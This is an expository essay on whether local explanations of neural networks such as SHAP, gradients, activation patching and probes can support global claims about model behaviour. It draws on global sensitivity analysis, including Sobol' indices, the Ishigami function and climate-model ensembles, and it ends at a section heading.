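# Can local explanations of neural networks be aggregated into trustworthy global claims about behaviour?

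## What is a local explanation, and what does a global claim assert?

A neural network is a function that computes an output from an input, such as a sentence or an image, using millions or billions of numbers learned from data. Nobody can read the reasons for an output directly off those numbers, so researchers have built methods to explain individual outputs. A *local explanation* is an account of why a model gave a particular output on one input. A *global claim* is a statement about how a model behaves over a distribution of inputs. Most explanation methods produce local explanations, but the people who use them mostly want to make global claims.

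Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, give an example of how people move from local explanations to a global claim. A classifier built on the language model RoBERTa sorts film reviews into positive and negative. One review calls a script "still memorable for some great one-liners" despite a shaky plot, and the classifier correctly labels it positive. SHAP, a method that divides the credit for one prediction among the features of the input, gives "memorable" a score of 0.48, "great" 0.37, "for" −0.02, "one-liners" −0.14 and "shaky" −0.39. A reader could easily conclude from this one review that the model relies on strongly positive words and ignores stop words (grammatical filler such as "for" and "the").

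Zhou and colleagues checked that conclusion against the rest of the data. Words at least as positive as "memorable", by the dataset's own sentiment ratings, scored 0.48 or higher only 3.1% of the time. To be right about 90% of these words, the reader would have to allow any score from −0.01 to 1, which rules out little more than scores that clearly favour "negative". Stop words scored within 0.05 of zero only 64% of the time. The reader was partly right, because strongly positive words reach 0.48 roughly fifteen times as often as randomly chosen words, which do so in about 0.2% of cases. But the general statement is false as it stands, and the reader could not have discovered that from the one review.

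Few people would make the same mistake about accuracy. The classifier labels 97.6% of positive reviews correctly, and anyone judging it would ask for that figure rather than for one correct answer. People seldom treat explanations this way, although many developers do look at more than one, usually by averaging. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers about their tools. All ten used rankings that average the absolute size of each feature's score over the training data, and several knew that the average could mislead them.

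### Four kinds of local evidence

The scores in the film review form an *attribution*, a local explanation that gives each input feature or internal component a number for its share in the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the model as $f$, the input as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and the attribution as a vector with one entry per feature. Numerical explanations are the ones people average, but there are other forms. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a model's own written account of its answer.

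The simplest attribution is the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

which is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ moves slightly away from its value in $x$ and every other feature stays where it is. A word cannot move slightly, so for text researchers take the derivative with respect to the word's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the word inside the network.

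A SHAP value $\phi_i(x)$ is a feature's contribution to one prediction, averaged over all subsets of the other features. Together the values add up to the whole difference between the prediction and a baseline:

$$\phi_1(x) + \dots + \phi_d(x) = f(x) - f_0,$$

where $f_0$ is the output when every feature is absent. "Absent" needs a definition. One can fill the gap with values drawn from other inputs, or average over inputs that share the features still present, and the two choices generally give different scores when features depend on one another. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone who builds a global claim on attributions has therefore made a consequential choice before averaging anything.

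The other two kinds of evidence come from inside the network. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and a given position in the text. *Activation patching* means replacing one internal activation with its value from another input and measuring how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation $a$ with the saved value, and compares the result with an undisturbed run:

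$$\Delta_a = m\big(x \text{ with } a \leftarrow a(x')\big) - m(x).$$

Here $x$ is the Colosseum prompt, $x'$ the Louvre prompt and $m$ some measure of the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, which in this case is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome".

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser tool that lets non-experts run this experiment. In its example, copying the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" from an Eiffel Tower prompt into a Colosseum prompt changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". That activation was sufficient to switch the city for this pair of prompts, but the result doesn't show whether the same layer does so for other landmarks. A philosophy student faced a similar problem in a workshop that preceded the tool. The student looked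 for gender stereotypes using a related technique, which translates intermediate activations into words. After a prompt that paired "actor" with "actress" and then gave "pilot", several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the student was still unsure how to "draw firm conclusions about general trends" from this.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as truth, from a network's internal activations. In the common linear form, its reading of one input is

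$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b),$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and the weights $w$ and $b$ come from fitting the probe to labelled examples. The reading concerns one input, but the weights depend on all the examples. If those examples are a narrow sample, say short factual statements of one grammatical form, then using the probe on anything else already assumes that a pattern in the sample holds more widely. So a probe raises the same question as a single attribution, even though many inputs went into it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that nobody can test whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic without inputs in which one changes and the other does not. They also limit what a successful probe establishes. If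 it predicts from some layer whether the model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable at that layer. It does not follow that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode something else that drives both.

### Six kinds of global claim

Most conclusions people draw from this sort of evidence fall into six kinds. Each is a claim about an *input distribution* $P$, which is the set of inputs the claim covers and how often each input occurs.

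A **no-effect** claim is a claim that some feature makes no difference, as in "the classifier ignores stop words". Read strictly, it means that two inputs from $P$ that differ only in that feature always get the same output, so one pair with different outputs refutes it. Usually people mean that the difference is negligible, and then they have to name a threshold, and a critic has to show that differences above it are not rare. A near-zero score on one input is weak support for either version, because the feature may matter only in combination with certain other features. The word "same", for example, carries almost no sentiment by the ratings that Zhou and colleagues used, yet it scored −0.82 in the review "They felt like the same movie to me."

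A **ranking** claim orders features by importance. Okeson and colleagues trained one model to predict whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year and another to predict the risk of death, and age came first in both when they averaged absolute SHAP values. A feature that ranked above age on the same measure over the same people would refute "age matters most". A different measure may well produce a different order without refuting the claim. For example, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values picks out features that matter enormously for a few people. The claim is therefore too vague to refute until someone names the measure. Age can also rank first without mattering equally for everyone.

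A **direction** claim gives the sign of an effect. Zhou and colleagues studied a second model, which judges whether two questions are paraphrases, and looked at words that appear in only one of the questions. In pairs the model judged not to be paraphrases, about 90% of these words had scores between −0.35 and 0.01, so they nearly always pushed towards "not a paraphrase". In pairs it judged to be paraphrases, no range narrow enough to be useful covered the scores. A single effect in the opposite direction refutes the claim that a feature always pushes one way. A claim about the average effect is refuted only if the average has the wrong sign, and the average can be positive even when a large minority of effects are negative.

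A **mechanism** claim is about how the model produces a behaviour. Often the claim is that a *circuit*, a small set of the network's components and connections, carries out the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented example in which one component copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron then turns the pair into "Prize". To test such a claim, they recommend corrupting everything outside the circuit, over a wide range of prompts, and checking whether the behaviour survives. If it doesn't, the circuit is incomplete. The reverse test, disabling part of the circuit, is harder to interpret. If the behaviour continues, that part may be irrelevant, or a backup component may have taken over, as researchers have observed in real models.

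A **rate** claim gives a frequency, such as the 97.6% of positive reviews that the classifier gets right. Individual exceptions don't count against it, but a fresh sample from $P$ does if the frequency there differs by more than chance would explain. A rate claim can also describe explanations. For example, "stop words score within 0.05 of zero 64% of the time" is true for the film reviews, although "the model ignores stop words" was false.

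A **"never"** claim rules out a behaviour, as in "the model never complies with a harmful request". One counterexample anywhere in $P$ refutes it, however improbable the input, and a run of successes can't prove it by itself. The evidence for it also tends to come from the wrong inputs. Joshi and colleagues describe an experimenter who induces refusal by editing a model's activations. The experiment shows that the edit changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the effect extends to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

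### Why the input distribution has to be stated

None of these claims has a definite truth value until someone specifies $P$. A small example in Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, shows this for rankings. Take the model

$$Y = 2Z_1 + 2Z_2 + 2Z_3 + 2Z_4,$$

with independent inputs whose standard deviations are 1, 2, 3 and 4. All four gradients equal 2 at every point, so the gradients put the inputs level. Yet the inputs account for about 3%, 13%, 30% and 53% of the variance of $Y$. The whole ranking comes from the spread of the inputs. Reverse the standard deviations and the ranking reverses too, although the function is the same. And if $Z_4$ never varied, a no-effect claim about it would be true and quite uninformative, much like the claim that a prompt's language has no effect when every test prompt is in English.

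For patching, choosing a distribution includes choosing which prompts to contrast. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a prompt about Angela Merkel, which the model completes with "Germany", with one about Joe Biden, which it completes with "America". Patching between the two can find components that handle the leader's identity, but not components that register that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for a country. They add that patching results cover only the model's behaviour on the prompts used.

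People who analyse simulations have run into the same difficulty. In *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) applied several methods to three environmental simulators and found the choice of input ranges particularly critical for all of them. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) proposes that, when several input distributions are plausible, an input should count as most important only if its lowest importance under any of them exceeds the highest importance of every other input.

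### Global sensitivity analysis

These simulation studies belong to the field of *global sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much of the uncertainty in a model's output comes from each of its uncertain inputs. To do this, the analyst specifies a distribution for the inputs, draws many combinations from it, and runs the model on each. Engineers, economists and environmental modellers have developed the methods since the 1970s and 1980s. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) argues that interpreting a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that machine-learning researchers have rebuilt some of the field's tools without noticing. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) still describes explainable AI and the statistical modelling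 of simulators as largely distinct fields.

Saltelli and colleagues insist that analysts decide what they mean by "important" before they compute anything, since each measure produces its own ranking. One of two classic aims, *factor prioritization*, is to find the input that would reduce the variance of the output most, on average, if one could learn its true value and fix it there. This gives a ranking claim with an explicit measure. The definition fits neural networks slightly loosely, because a word in a review has no true value to discover, unlike an uncertain constant in a climate model. It still makes sense to claim that knowing one feature would narrow down the output more than knowing any other.

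The aim of *factor fixing* is to find inputs that can be set anywhere in their range without appreciably changing the output. This corresponds to the tolerant form of the no-effect claim, and it requires that the input have no appreciable influence, alone or in combination with others. IMMM-SFA's e-book chapter *Sensitivity Analysis* illustrates both prioritization and fixing with energy demand. "Growing populations and increasing temperatures are the leading factors" is a result of prioritization, and a finding that changing diets are inconsequential would justify fixing that input.

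Saltelli and colleagues describe another aim, *factor mapping*, which asks which input values push the output past a threshold, such as a permitted dose of a contaminant. Counting how often the output passes the threshold gives a rate claim. None of these aims corresponds directly to a mechanism claim, because they relate a model's inputs to its output and don't address what happens inside it. But Scholbeck and colleagues allow any variable part of a system to count as an input, and activation patching in effect treats an activation as an input.

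## Why do engineers and climate modellers distrust sensitivities measured at one point?

The most obvious way to find out which of a model's inputs matter is to change them one at a time. The analyst gives every input a reference value, moves one input to the top of its range and then to the bottom, and records the output each time. That input then goes back to its reference value and the next one moves. For input $i$ the result is

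$$s_i = \frac{y_i^{\max} - y_i^{\min}}{x_i^{\max} - x_i^{\min}},$$

where $y_i^{\max}$ and $y_i^{\min}$ are the outputs with input $i$ at the two ends of its range and every other input at its reference value. This is *one-at-a-time analysis*. It is cheap, since a model with $d$ inputs needs only about $2d$ runs, and it is easy to interpret, because any change in the output must come from the one input that moved.

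A partial derivative measures the effect of a vanishingly small change in one input while the others stay fixed. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) therefore class derivatives taken at a single point as one-at-a-time analysis, however efficiently a program computes them. The gradients that researchers use to explain neural networks belong to this class, with the input being explained as the reference point. Patching a single activation does too, with the undisturbed run supplying the reference values.

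### When one point is enough

One point is enough if the model is linear, meaning that

$$f(x) = a_0 + a_1 x_1 + \dots + a_d x_d.$$

The derivative with respect to $x_i$ is then $a_i$ everywhere, so measuring it at one point is enough. But a ranking of the inputs by share of variance also depends on their spreads, as in the earlier example with four equal gradients.

Nonlinearity breaks this because the slope changes along the range of the input itself. Tarantola (2010), in *Sensitivity Analysis as an ingredient of modelling*, works through the model

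$$f(x_1, x_2) = 4x_1^2 + 3x_2,$$

with both inputs spread evenly between −½ and ½. At the centre the derivative is 0 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ appears not to matter. At $x_1 = ½$ its derivative is 4 and it appears to matter more than $x_2$. Moving $x_1$ across its full range is no help, because the output is the same at both ends and $s_1$ is again zero. Over the whole distribution, $x_1$ accounts for about 11% of the variance of the output. (This share is its first-order index.)

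An analyst could fix that mistake by trying a few more values of $x_1$, because the effects of the two inputs add and the curve for $x_1$ has the same shape whatever the value of $x_2$. But varying one input at a time can't reveal an interaction between them. If $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs between −1 and 1 and a reference point of zero, every one-at-a-time run returns zero, although the output ranges from −1 to 1 when both inputs move. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, so the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. Words in a sentence also interact. The word "not" makes "good" a criticism and "bad" faint praise, so a model that classifies reviews accurately can't give "not" one fixed effect.

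A single derivative is safe to generalise from only if the model is linear, and full one-at-a-time curves are safe only if the model's inputs don't interact. Few people who explain a neural network have grounds to assume either condition.

### A sphere inside a cube

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses a geometric argument to show how much of a model's behaviour one-at-a-time analysis can miss. Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 1, so the possible combinations of $d$ inputs form a cube with sides of length 1. The analyst starts at the centre and moves one input at a time by up to ½. This reaches, at most, the centres of the cube's faces, and never a corner, where several inputs are extreme together.

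All the points therefore lie inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, which has a radius of ½. The sphere's share of the cube's volume is

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d \, \Gamma(d/2 + 1)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The share is 79% for two inputs, 52% for three and 16% for five. For ten it is 0.25%, and for twenty about one part in 40 million. The corners meanwhile multiply and recede. A ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 of them, each about 1.58 from the centre, while the middle of a face is still only 0.5 away.

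The sphere overstates how much of the space a one-at-a-time analysis explores, because the points lie only on $d$ lines through the centre, and these lines have no volume. Saltelli and colleagues therefore conclude that such an analysis of ten inputs leaves more than 99.75% of the space unexplored.

This result describes where the points are, but the size of the error depends on how the function behaves away from the cross. One-at-a-time analysis describes a linear model of ten inputs perfectly, even though the sphere fills the same tiny fraction of the cube. With only two inputs the circle fills most of the square, yet the method can still fail if the inputs interact strongly.

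Designs that change several parameters together can also have low coverage. Irvine, Gregoire and colleagues (2013), in *An efficient method to generate a perturbed parameter ensemble*, planned 200 runs of a climate model using such a design. They divided each parameter's range into a low half and a high half and counted the possible combinations of halves. Two hundred runs could cover 78% of the combinations for eight parameters, but only 20% for ten and 5% for twelve. They settled on eight. At least some runs in such a design contain joint changes, so interactions can affect the results, which is impossible in a one-at-a-time design however many points it has.

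The argument also treats every part of the cube as equally worth exploring. For a language model, most of the cube would be gibberish, which a claim about film reviews doesn't cover. The 0.25% figure is therefore not a sound estimate of what a gradient misses in a neural network. The point about the cross still applies, because real reviews differ from one another in many words at once and so don't lie on a cross around any one review.

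One-at-a-time steps can still be useful if the analyst repeats them from many starting points spread over the space. Saltelli and colleagues classify such methods as global, even when each step is a derivative.

### How common the practice is

Saltelli and colleagues also checked how often published work relies on a single reference point. They searched the Scopus database for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords. They took the twenty most cited papers in each of 19 fields and discarded 44 that contained no usable analysis, which left 280. Of these, 34% used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis and 41% used global methods. The other 25% used an unclear method or included no sensitivity analysis.

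The abstract nevertheless gives 42% as the share of papers that fail. That figure probably leaves out the unclear cases, as does the summary table in an earlier version that Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) posted under the same title. The table splits the remaining cases into 42% one-at-a-time and 58% global. The counts by field, which both versions print, give the same split, since 215 of the 512 analyses are one-at-a-time and 297 are global. (The total exceeds 280 because a paper that belongs to several fields counts once in each.) So 42% is a share of the analyses with an identifiable method, and 34% is the better figure for all the papers.

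One-at-a-time analysis is fine for a linear model, so neither number is the share of papers with an unsound method. The reviewers judged 7% of the models linear and 61% nonlinear, and could not tell for the other 32%. They found that 57 of the 280 papers (20%) had definitely applied a one-at-a-time method to a nonlinear model. In another 125 papers, either the method or the linearity of the model was unclear. Counting all of those as failures raises the share to 65%, while excluding them makes it 37%. The 65% figure treats poor reporting as equivalent to a wrong method, which is a defensible standard for a journal but a poor estimate of how many analyses are wrong. The evidence directly establishes only the 20%. It shows that the method was unsuitable in those 57 papers, but nobody reran the analyses to see whether their conclusions would change.

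UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), an article from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, reported Saltelli's view that 96% of published sensitivity analyses were erroneous, which is well above all these figures. Ordinary practice may be worse than the review suggests, because Saltelli and colleagues chose highly cited papers on the assumption that these are at least as rigorous as the average in their field.

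Global methods appeared in more than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology but in only about 10% of those in pharmacology and toxicology. The share was also low in earth science, even though the field relies on large computer models. Medical researchers often ran a simulation in which all the inputs varied together to find the spread of the output, then changed the inputs one at a time to find out which of them mattered. They could have ranked the inputs using the runs they already had, by making a scatterplot of the output against each input.

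Saltelli and colleagues speculate about why the practice persists. Modelling isn't a single discipline, so each field teaches its own customs, and researchers copy the methods of highly cited papers, many of which are deficient. Many scientists also confuse sensitivity analysis with uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the output is without identifying which inputs are responsible. Global methods require statistical training that some modellers lack, and they had been mature for only about 25 years, perhaps too short a time for them to spread. The 2017 version adds that modellers often trust their reference point and don't want to move far from it.

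Modellers have two further reasons to avoid varying all the inputs at once. The first is that the model may crash. About half of the 200 simulations that Irvine and colleagues started failed to complete their first 20 simulated years. Saltelli and colleagues regard such crashes as a benefit, since a global analysis nearly always turns up errors in the model. The second is that a cost-benefit study that allows for all its uncertainties may produce a range from large losses to large gains, which is seldom what the client hoped for.

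### Two estimates from one climate model

Two teams studied nearly the same climate model, one by changing its parameters one at a time and the other by changing them together. Both wanted to find its *climate sensitivity*, the eventual rise in global average temperature after carbon dioxide doubles. A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes hundreds of kilometres wide. It represents anything smaller, such as a cloud, with formulas that have adjustable parameters. Experts can only suggest a plausible range for each parameter.

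In 2004 James Murphy and colleagues at the UK Met Office's Hadley Centre changed 29 of these parameters one at a time, which gave them 53 versions of the model. They wanted a probability distribution over all the combinations, and running every combination was out of the question: with only a high and a low setting for each parameter there would be more than 500 million. So they assumed that the separate effects add. Rougier (2004), in *Brief Communication Arising*, a statistician's comment on the study, writes the assumption as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the predicted output is

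$$\mu(x) = \alpha + \sum_{j} b_j \,(x_j - \bar{x}_j),$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the standard value of parameter $j$, and the slope $b_j$ takes one value above the standard setting and another below it. The two slopes allow for some nonlinearity. But no term contains two parameters together, so the formula has no interactions. Murphy's team allowed for them by adding a random error to the predictions, whose size they judged from 13 further runs with several parameters changed at once.

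They then predicted the climate sensitivity of about four million random combinations. When they gave more weight to versions that reproduced the present climate well, the 5 to 95% range was 2.4 to 5.4 °C, according to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science. With equal weights, the range was 1.9 to 5.3 °C.

Tarantola lists the study among one-at-a-time designs that "poorly explore the input space". That fairly describes the 53 runs, but it is slightly harsh on a team that knew about the problem and made joint runs to measure it. But the 13 versions in those joint runs had sensitivities between 3.1 and 4.9 °C, so they tested the assumption in the middle of the distribution and not at its upper end. Rougier also noticed that the team seemed to have left the additive formula's error out of the weights, as though the formula reproduced the model's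 present-day climate exactly.

Stainforth, Aina and colleagues, in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response* (2005), used the same atmospheric model but often changed several parameters at once. They varied six parameters that affect clouds and rain, using two or three values for each. Members of the public ran the simulations on their home computers, which made thousands of runs possible. The team analysed 2,578 simulations. After they removed unstable runs and averaged runs that differed only in their starting conditions, they had 414 versions of the model, out of 486 possible combinations of settings. They also dropped six versions that cooled because of the simplified ocean. The rest had climate sensitivities from 1.9 to 11.5 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). Most were close to the standard model's 3.4 K, but 4.2% were above 8 K.

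Stainforth and colleagues used these runs to test whether the effects of changing parameters one at a time predict the effect of changing them together. For each version with several altered parameters, they added up the effects that the same alterations had produced separately and compared the sum with the simulation. The sums gave "some insight" but systematically underestimated the sensitivity. More than 20% of them were off by over two standard errors, compared with about 5% expected if the errors were normally distributed and correctly estimated. The team concluded that robust probabilities appear to require large ensembles in which parameters are changed together.

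The predictions were least certain at the high end because of how sensitivity is calculated. The teams added up changes in the feedback parameter $\lambda$, which measures how strongly the planet sheds extra heat as it warms. Climate sensitivity is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide divided by $\lambda$. With a typical heating of 3.7 watts per square metre, lowering $\lambda$ from 1.1 to 0.9 raises the sensitivity from 3.4 to 4.1 K, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the sensitivity from 7.4 to 12.3 K. An error of the same size in the sum therefore changes the predicted sensitivity far more for the versions that warm most, which are also the ones that people planning for climate risk most need to know about.

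However, the difference between the ranges of 2.4 to 5.4 °C and 1.9 to 11.5 °C cannot all be attributed to interactions. The first range was weighted by fit to observations and leaves out the most extreme 5% at each end, whereas the second was unweighted and runs from the lowest version to the highest. The teams also varied different numbers of parameters. The IPCC cites a later analysis that used observations to constrain the Stainforth simulations and found a 5 to 95% range of 2.2 to 6.8 °C, which is much closer to the first range. The IPCC attributes such differences to the choice of parameters, their assumed ranges and the use of observations. The comparison within the Stainforth experiment is better evidence about interactions, because the model and the parameter values were the same on both sides.

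The highest sensitivities also depend heavily on the entrainment coefficient, which governs how much surrounding air mixes into rising clouds. When Stainforth and colleagues left out every version with a changed entrainment coefficient, no sensitivities above 8 K remained. Irvine and colleagues later found that versions of a related model with low entrainment built up very large amounts of water vapour high in the atmosphere as carbon dioxide rose. One version responded so implausibly that the team decided to drop such versions from future experiments. Murphy, Clark and colleagues (2011) report in *Perturbed parameter ensembles as a tool for sampling model uncertainties* that similar changes to an American climate model produced sensitivities of only 2.2 to 3.2 K, compared with 1.7 to 9.9 K in the home-computer project.

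These are good reasons to doubt that the real climate could warm by 11 degrees, but the additive prediction still fails to describe the model. The model does warm that much under some settings that experts had called plausible, and a claim about its behaviour across the plausible settings has to cover those cases.

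## How is a model's behaviour over all its inputs divided among them?

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of how much a model's output varies when all its inputs vary at once. If the inputs are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others, the variance divides into parts, one for each input and each interaction between inputs, that add up to the total.

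*The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues) traces the idea to a 1905 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson. The mathematician Ilya Sobol′ published the full framework in 1993, and analysts call the resulting shares Sobol′ indices.

### From the mean to the interactions

Write the output as $Y = f(x_1, \dots, x_d)$. The decomposition starts with the mean output over the whole input distribution:

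$$f_0 = E[Y].$$

Next, hold $x_i$ at some value, average the output over all the other inputs, and subtract the mean:

$$f_i(x_i) = E[Y \mid x_i] - f_0.$$

This gives a curve that describes the effect of $x_i$ alone. Unlike a one-at-a-time curve, it averages over the other inputs instead of fixing them. For two inputs, do the same and also subtract their separate effects:

$$f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) = E[Y \mid x_i, x_j] - f_i(x_i) - f_j(x_j) - f_0.$$

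What remains is the interaction between $x_i$ and $x_j$. Terms for three inputs, four inputs and so on follow the same pattern, and together all the terms reproduce the model exactly:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij} + \dots + f_{12\dots d}.$$

If both inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the mean and both single-input terms of the product $x_1 x_2$ are zero, so the pair term is the entire function. The model $4x_1^2 + 3x_2$ has no pair term.

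Each term except $f_0$ averages to zero over any one of its inputs when the others are held fixed. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) defines the decomposition by this property, which also makes the terms uncorrelated. For example, to average the product of $f_1$ and $f_{12}$ over all inputs, we can start with $x_2$. Since $f_1$ doesn't contain $x_2$, it acts as a constant, and $f_{12}$ averages to zero, so the product does too. The argument works for any two different terms, because one of them always contains an input that the other lacks.

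Now square $Y - f_0$ and take the average. All the products of different terms vanish, which leaves only the squares:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{12\dots d},$$

where $V_i$ is the variance of $f_i$, $V_{ij}$ that of $f_{ij}$, and so on. This step needs independence. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An Approximation Theoretic Perspective of Sobol' Indices with Dependent Variables*, give an example with correlated inputs in which one of the "shares" is negative.

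### Two indices for each input

The *first-order index* of an input is the share of output variance due to that input acting alone, averaged over the others:

$$S_i = \frac{V_i}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid x_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

Saltelli and colleagues explain the index with a scatterplot of the output against $x_i$. They divide the plot into thin vertical slices and average the output in each. The index is high if these averages vary a lot between slices. It equals the fraction by which the output's variance would fall, on average, if we learned the value of $x_i$.

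The *total index* adds every interaction that the input takes part in. With $x_{\sim i}$ standing for all the inputs except $x_i$, it is

$$T_i = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

To compute it from this formula, we fix all the other inputs, take the variance of the output as $x_i$ varies, and then average that variance over the settings of the other inputs.

An exercise from Saltelli and colleagues shows how much first-order and total indices can differ. The model multiplies two independent, normally distributed inputs, with means of 1 and 2 and standard deviations of 3 and 2. The first input accounts for 47% of the output variance by itself, the second for 5%, and their interaction for 47%. The interaction counts towards both total indices, so they are 0.95 and 0.53 and add up to more than 1. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices might drop the second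 input, although it contributes to more than half of the variance, either by itself or through the interaction.

A model with ten inputs has 1,023 separate shares, too many to inspect. Saltelli and colleagues recommend reporting each input's first-order and total indices, twenty numbers in this case. These indices don't show which inputs interact with each other, but an input whose two indices differ interacts with at least one other.

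### The total index as a prediction error

Suppose someone has to predict the model's output from every input except $x_i$, using any function $g(x_{\sim i})$ they like. For a given setting of the other inputs, the output still varies with $x_i$, but $g$ can return only one number. The best choice is the average output for that setting. Any other choice adds to the error:

$$E\big[(Y - g)^2\big] = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x_{\sim i})] + E\big[(E[Y \mid x_{\sim i}] - g)^2\big].$$

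The choice of $g$ affects only the second part, which is never negative and falls to zero when $g$ is that average. So

$$\min_g E\big[(Y - g(x_{\sim i}))^2\big] = T_i \, \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The total index, before division by the variance, is thus the smallest mean squared error that any function, including another neural network of any size, can achieve without $x_i$. Hart and Gremaud prove that this also holds for dependent inputs.

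The total index gives a precise meaning to the claim that a feature has no effect. A total index of zero means that the output doesn't depend on the feature, except perhaps on a set of inputs with zero probability. If the total index is 0.01, some function that doesn't use the feature reproduces the output with a root mean squared error of a tenth of the output's standard deviation. Its error is one standard deviation or more on at most 1% of inputs, since more frequent errors of that size would push the mean squared error above 1% of the output's variance.

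People usually delete the feature or set it to a fixed value rather than build the best possible predictor. Sobol′ proved that, whatever the fixed value, the mean squared error as a fraction of the variance is never below $T_i$. If the analyst draws the value at random from the feature's own distribution, the expected error is $2T_i$, and the chance of staying below $3T_i$ is at least one half, though some values can give a far larger error.

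Inputs with small total indices can also matter a lot together. For independent inputs, the total index of a group is at most the sum of its members' indices, so removing ten features at 0.001 each loses at most 0.01 of the output's variance. But in an additive model with a thousand equally influential inputs, each input also has a total index of 0.001, and together they account for all of the variance.

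### The Ishigami function

Analysts often test their methods on the Ishigami function,

$$Y = \sin x_1 + 7 \sin^2 x_2 + 0.1\, x_3^4 \sin x_1,$$

with three independent inputs, each uniform from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. It is simple enough to decompose by hand. Over that range $\sin x_1$ averages to 0, $\sin^2 x_2$ to ½, and $x_3^4$ to $\pi^4/5$, or about 19.5. The mean output is therefore 3.5, and the other terms are

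$$f_1 = \Big(1 + \frac{\pi^4}{50}\Big)\sin x_1 \approx 2.95 \sin x_1,$$

$$f_2 = 7\sin^2 x_2 - 3.5, \qquad f_3 = 0,$$

$$f_{13} = 0.1\Big(x_3^4 - \frac{\pi^4}{5}\Big)\sin x_1.$$

The term $f_3$ is zero because, for any fixed $x_3$, the positive and negative values of $\sin x_1$ cancel. The remaining interactions are zero as well. The variances of the three nonzero terms, for which OpenTURNS's *The Ishigami function*, a page of documentation for a statistical software library, gives formulas, are

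$$V_1 \approx 4.35, \qquad V_2 \approx 6.13, \qquad V_{13} \approx 3.37.$$

They add up to the total variance of about 13.84. Dividing by that total gives the indices:

| Input | Gradient at the origin | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The gradient at a general point is

$$\big(\cos x_1\,(1 + 0.1x_3^4),\;\; 7\sin 2x_2,\;\; 0.4\,x_3^3 \sin x_1\big),$$

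which is (1, 0, 0) at the origin. A local analysis there finds only $x_1$. It misses $x_2$, which has the largest first-order index, and $x_3$, which acts only through its interaction with $x_1$. Moving each input from one end of its range to the other, with the rest at zero, is worse still, because the output is zero at both ends every time. Plotting the full one-at-a-time curves would reveal $x_2$, but the curve for $x_3$ is flat.

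The input $x_3$ affects the output, but its first-order index is zero because learning $x_3$ alone doesn't reduce the output's variance on average. Learning that $x_3 = 0$ would cut the variance from 13.8 to 6.6, but learning that $x_3 = \pi$ would raise it to 63.8. Averaged over all possible values of $x_3$, the variance stays at 13.8.

For this function, the error also depends heavily on the value at which a feature is fixed. Setting $x_3$ to about 2.10 produces an error of 0.24 times the variance, the minimum that Sobol′'s result allows. Setting it to 0 produces an error of 0.38 times the variance, and setting it to $\pi$ produces 2.44 times the variance, which is ten times the total index. A test that replaces a feature with a baseline therefore partly measures the effect of the baseline.

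### Which index supports which claim

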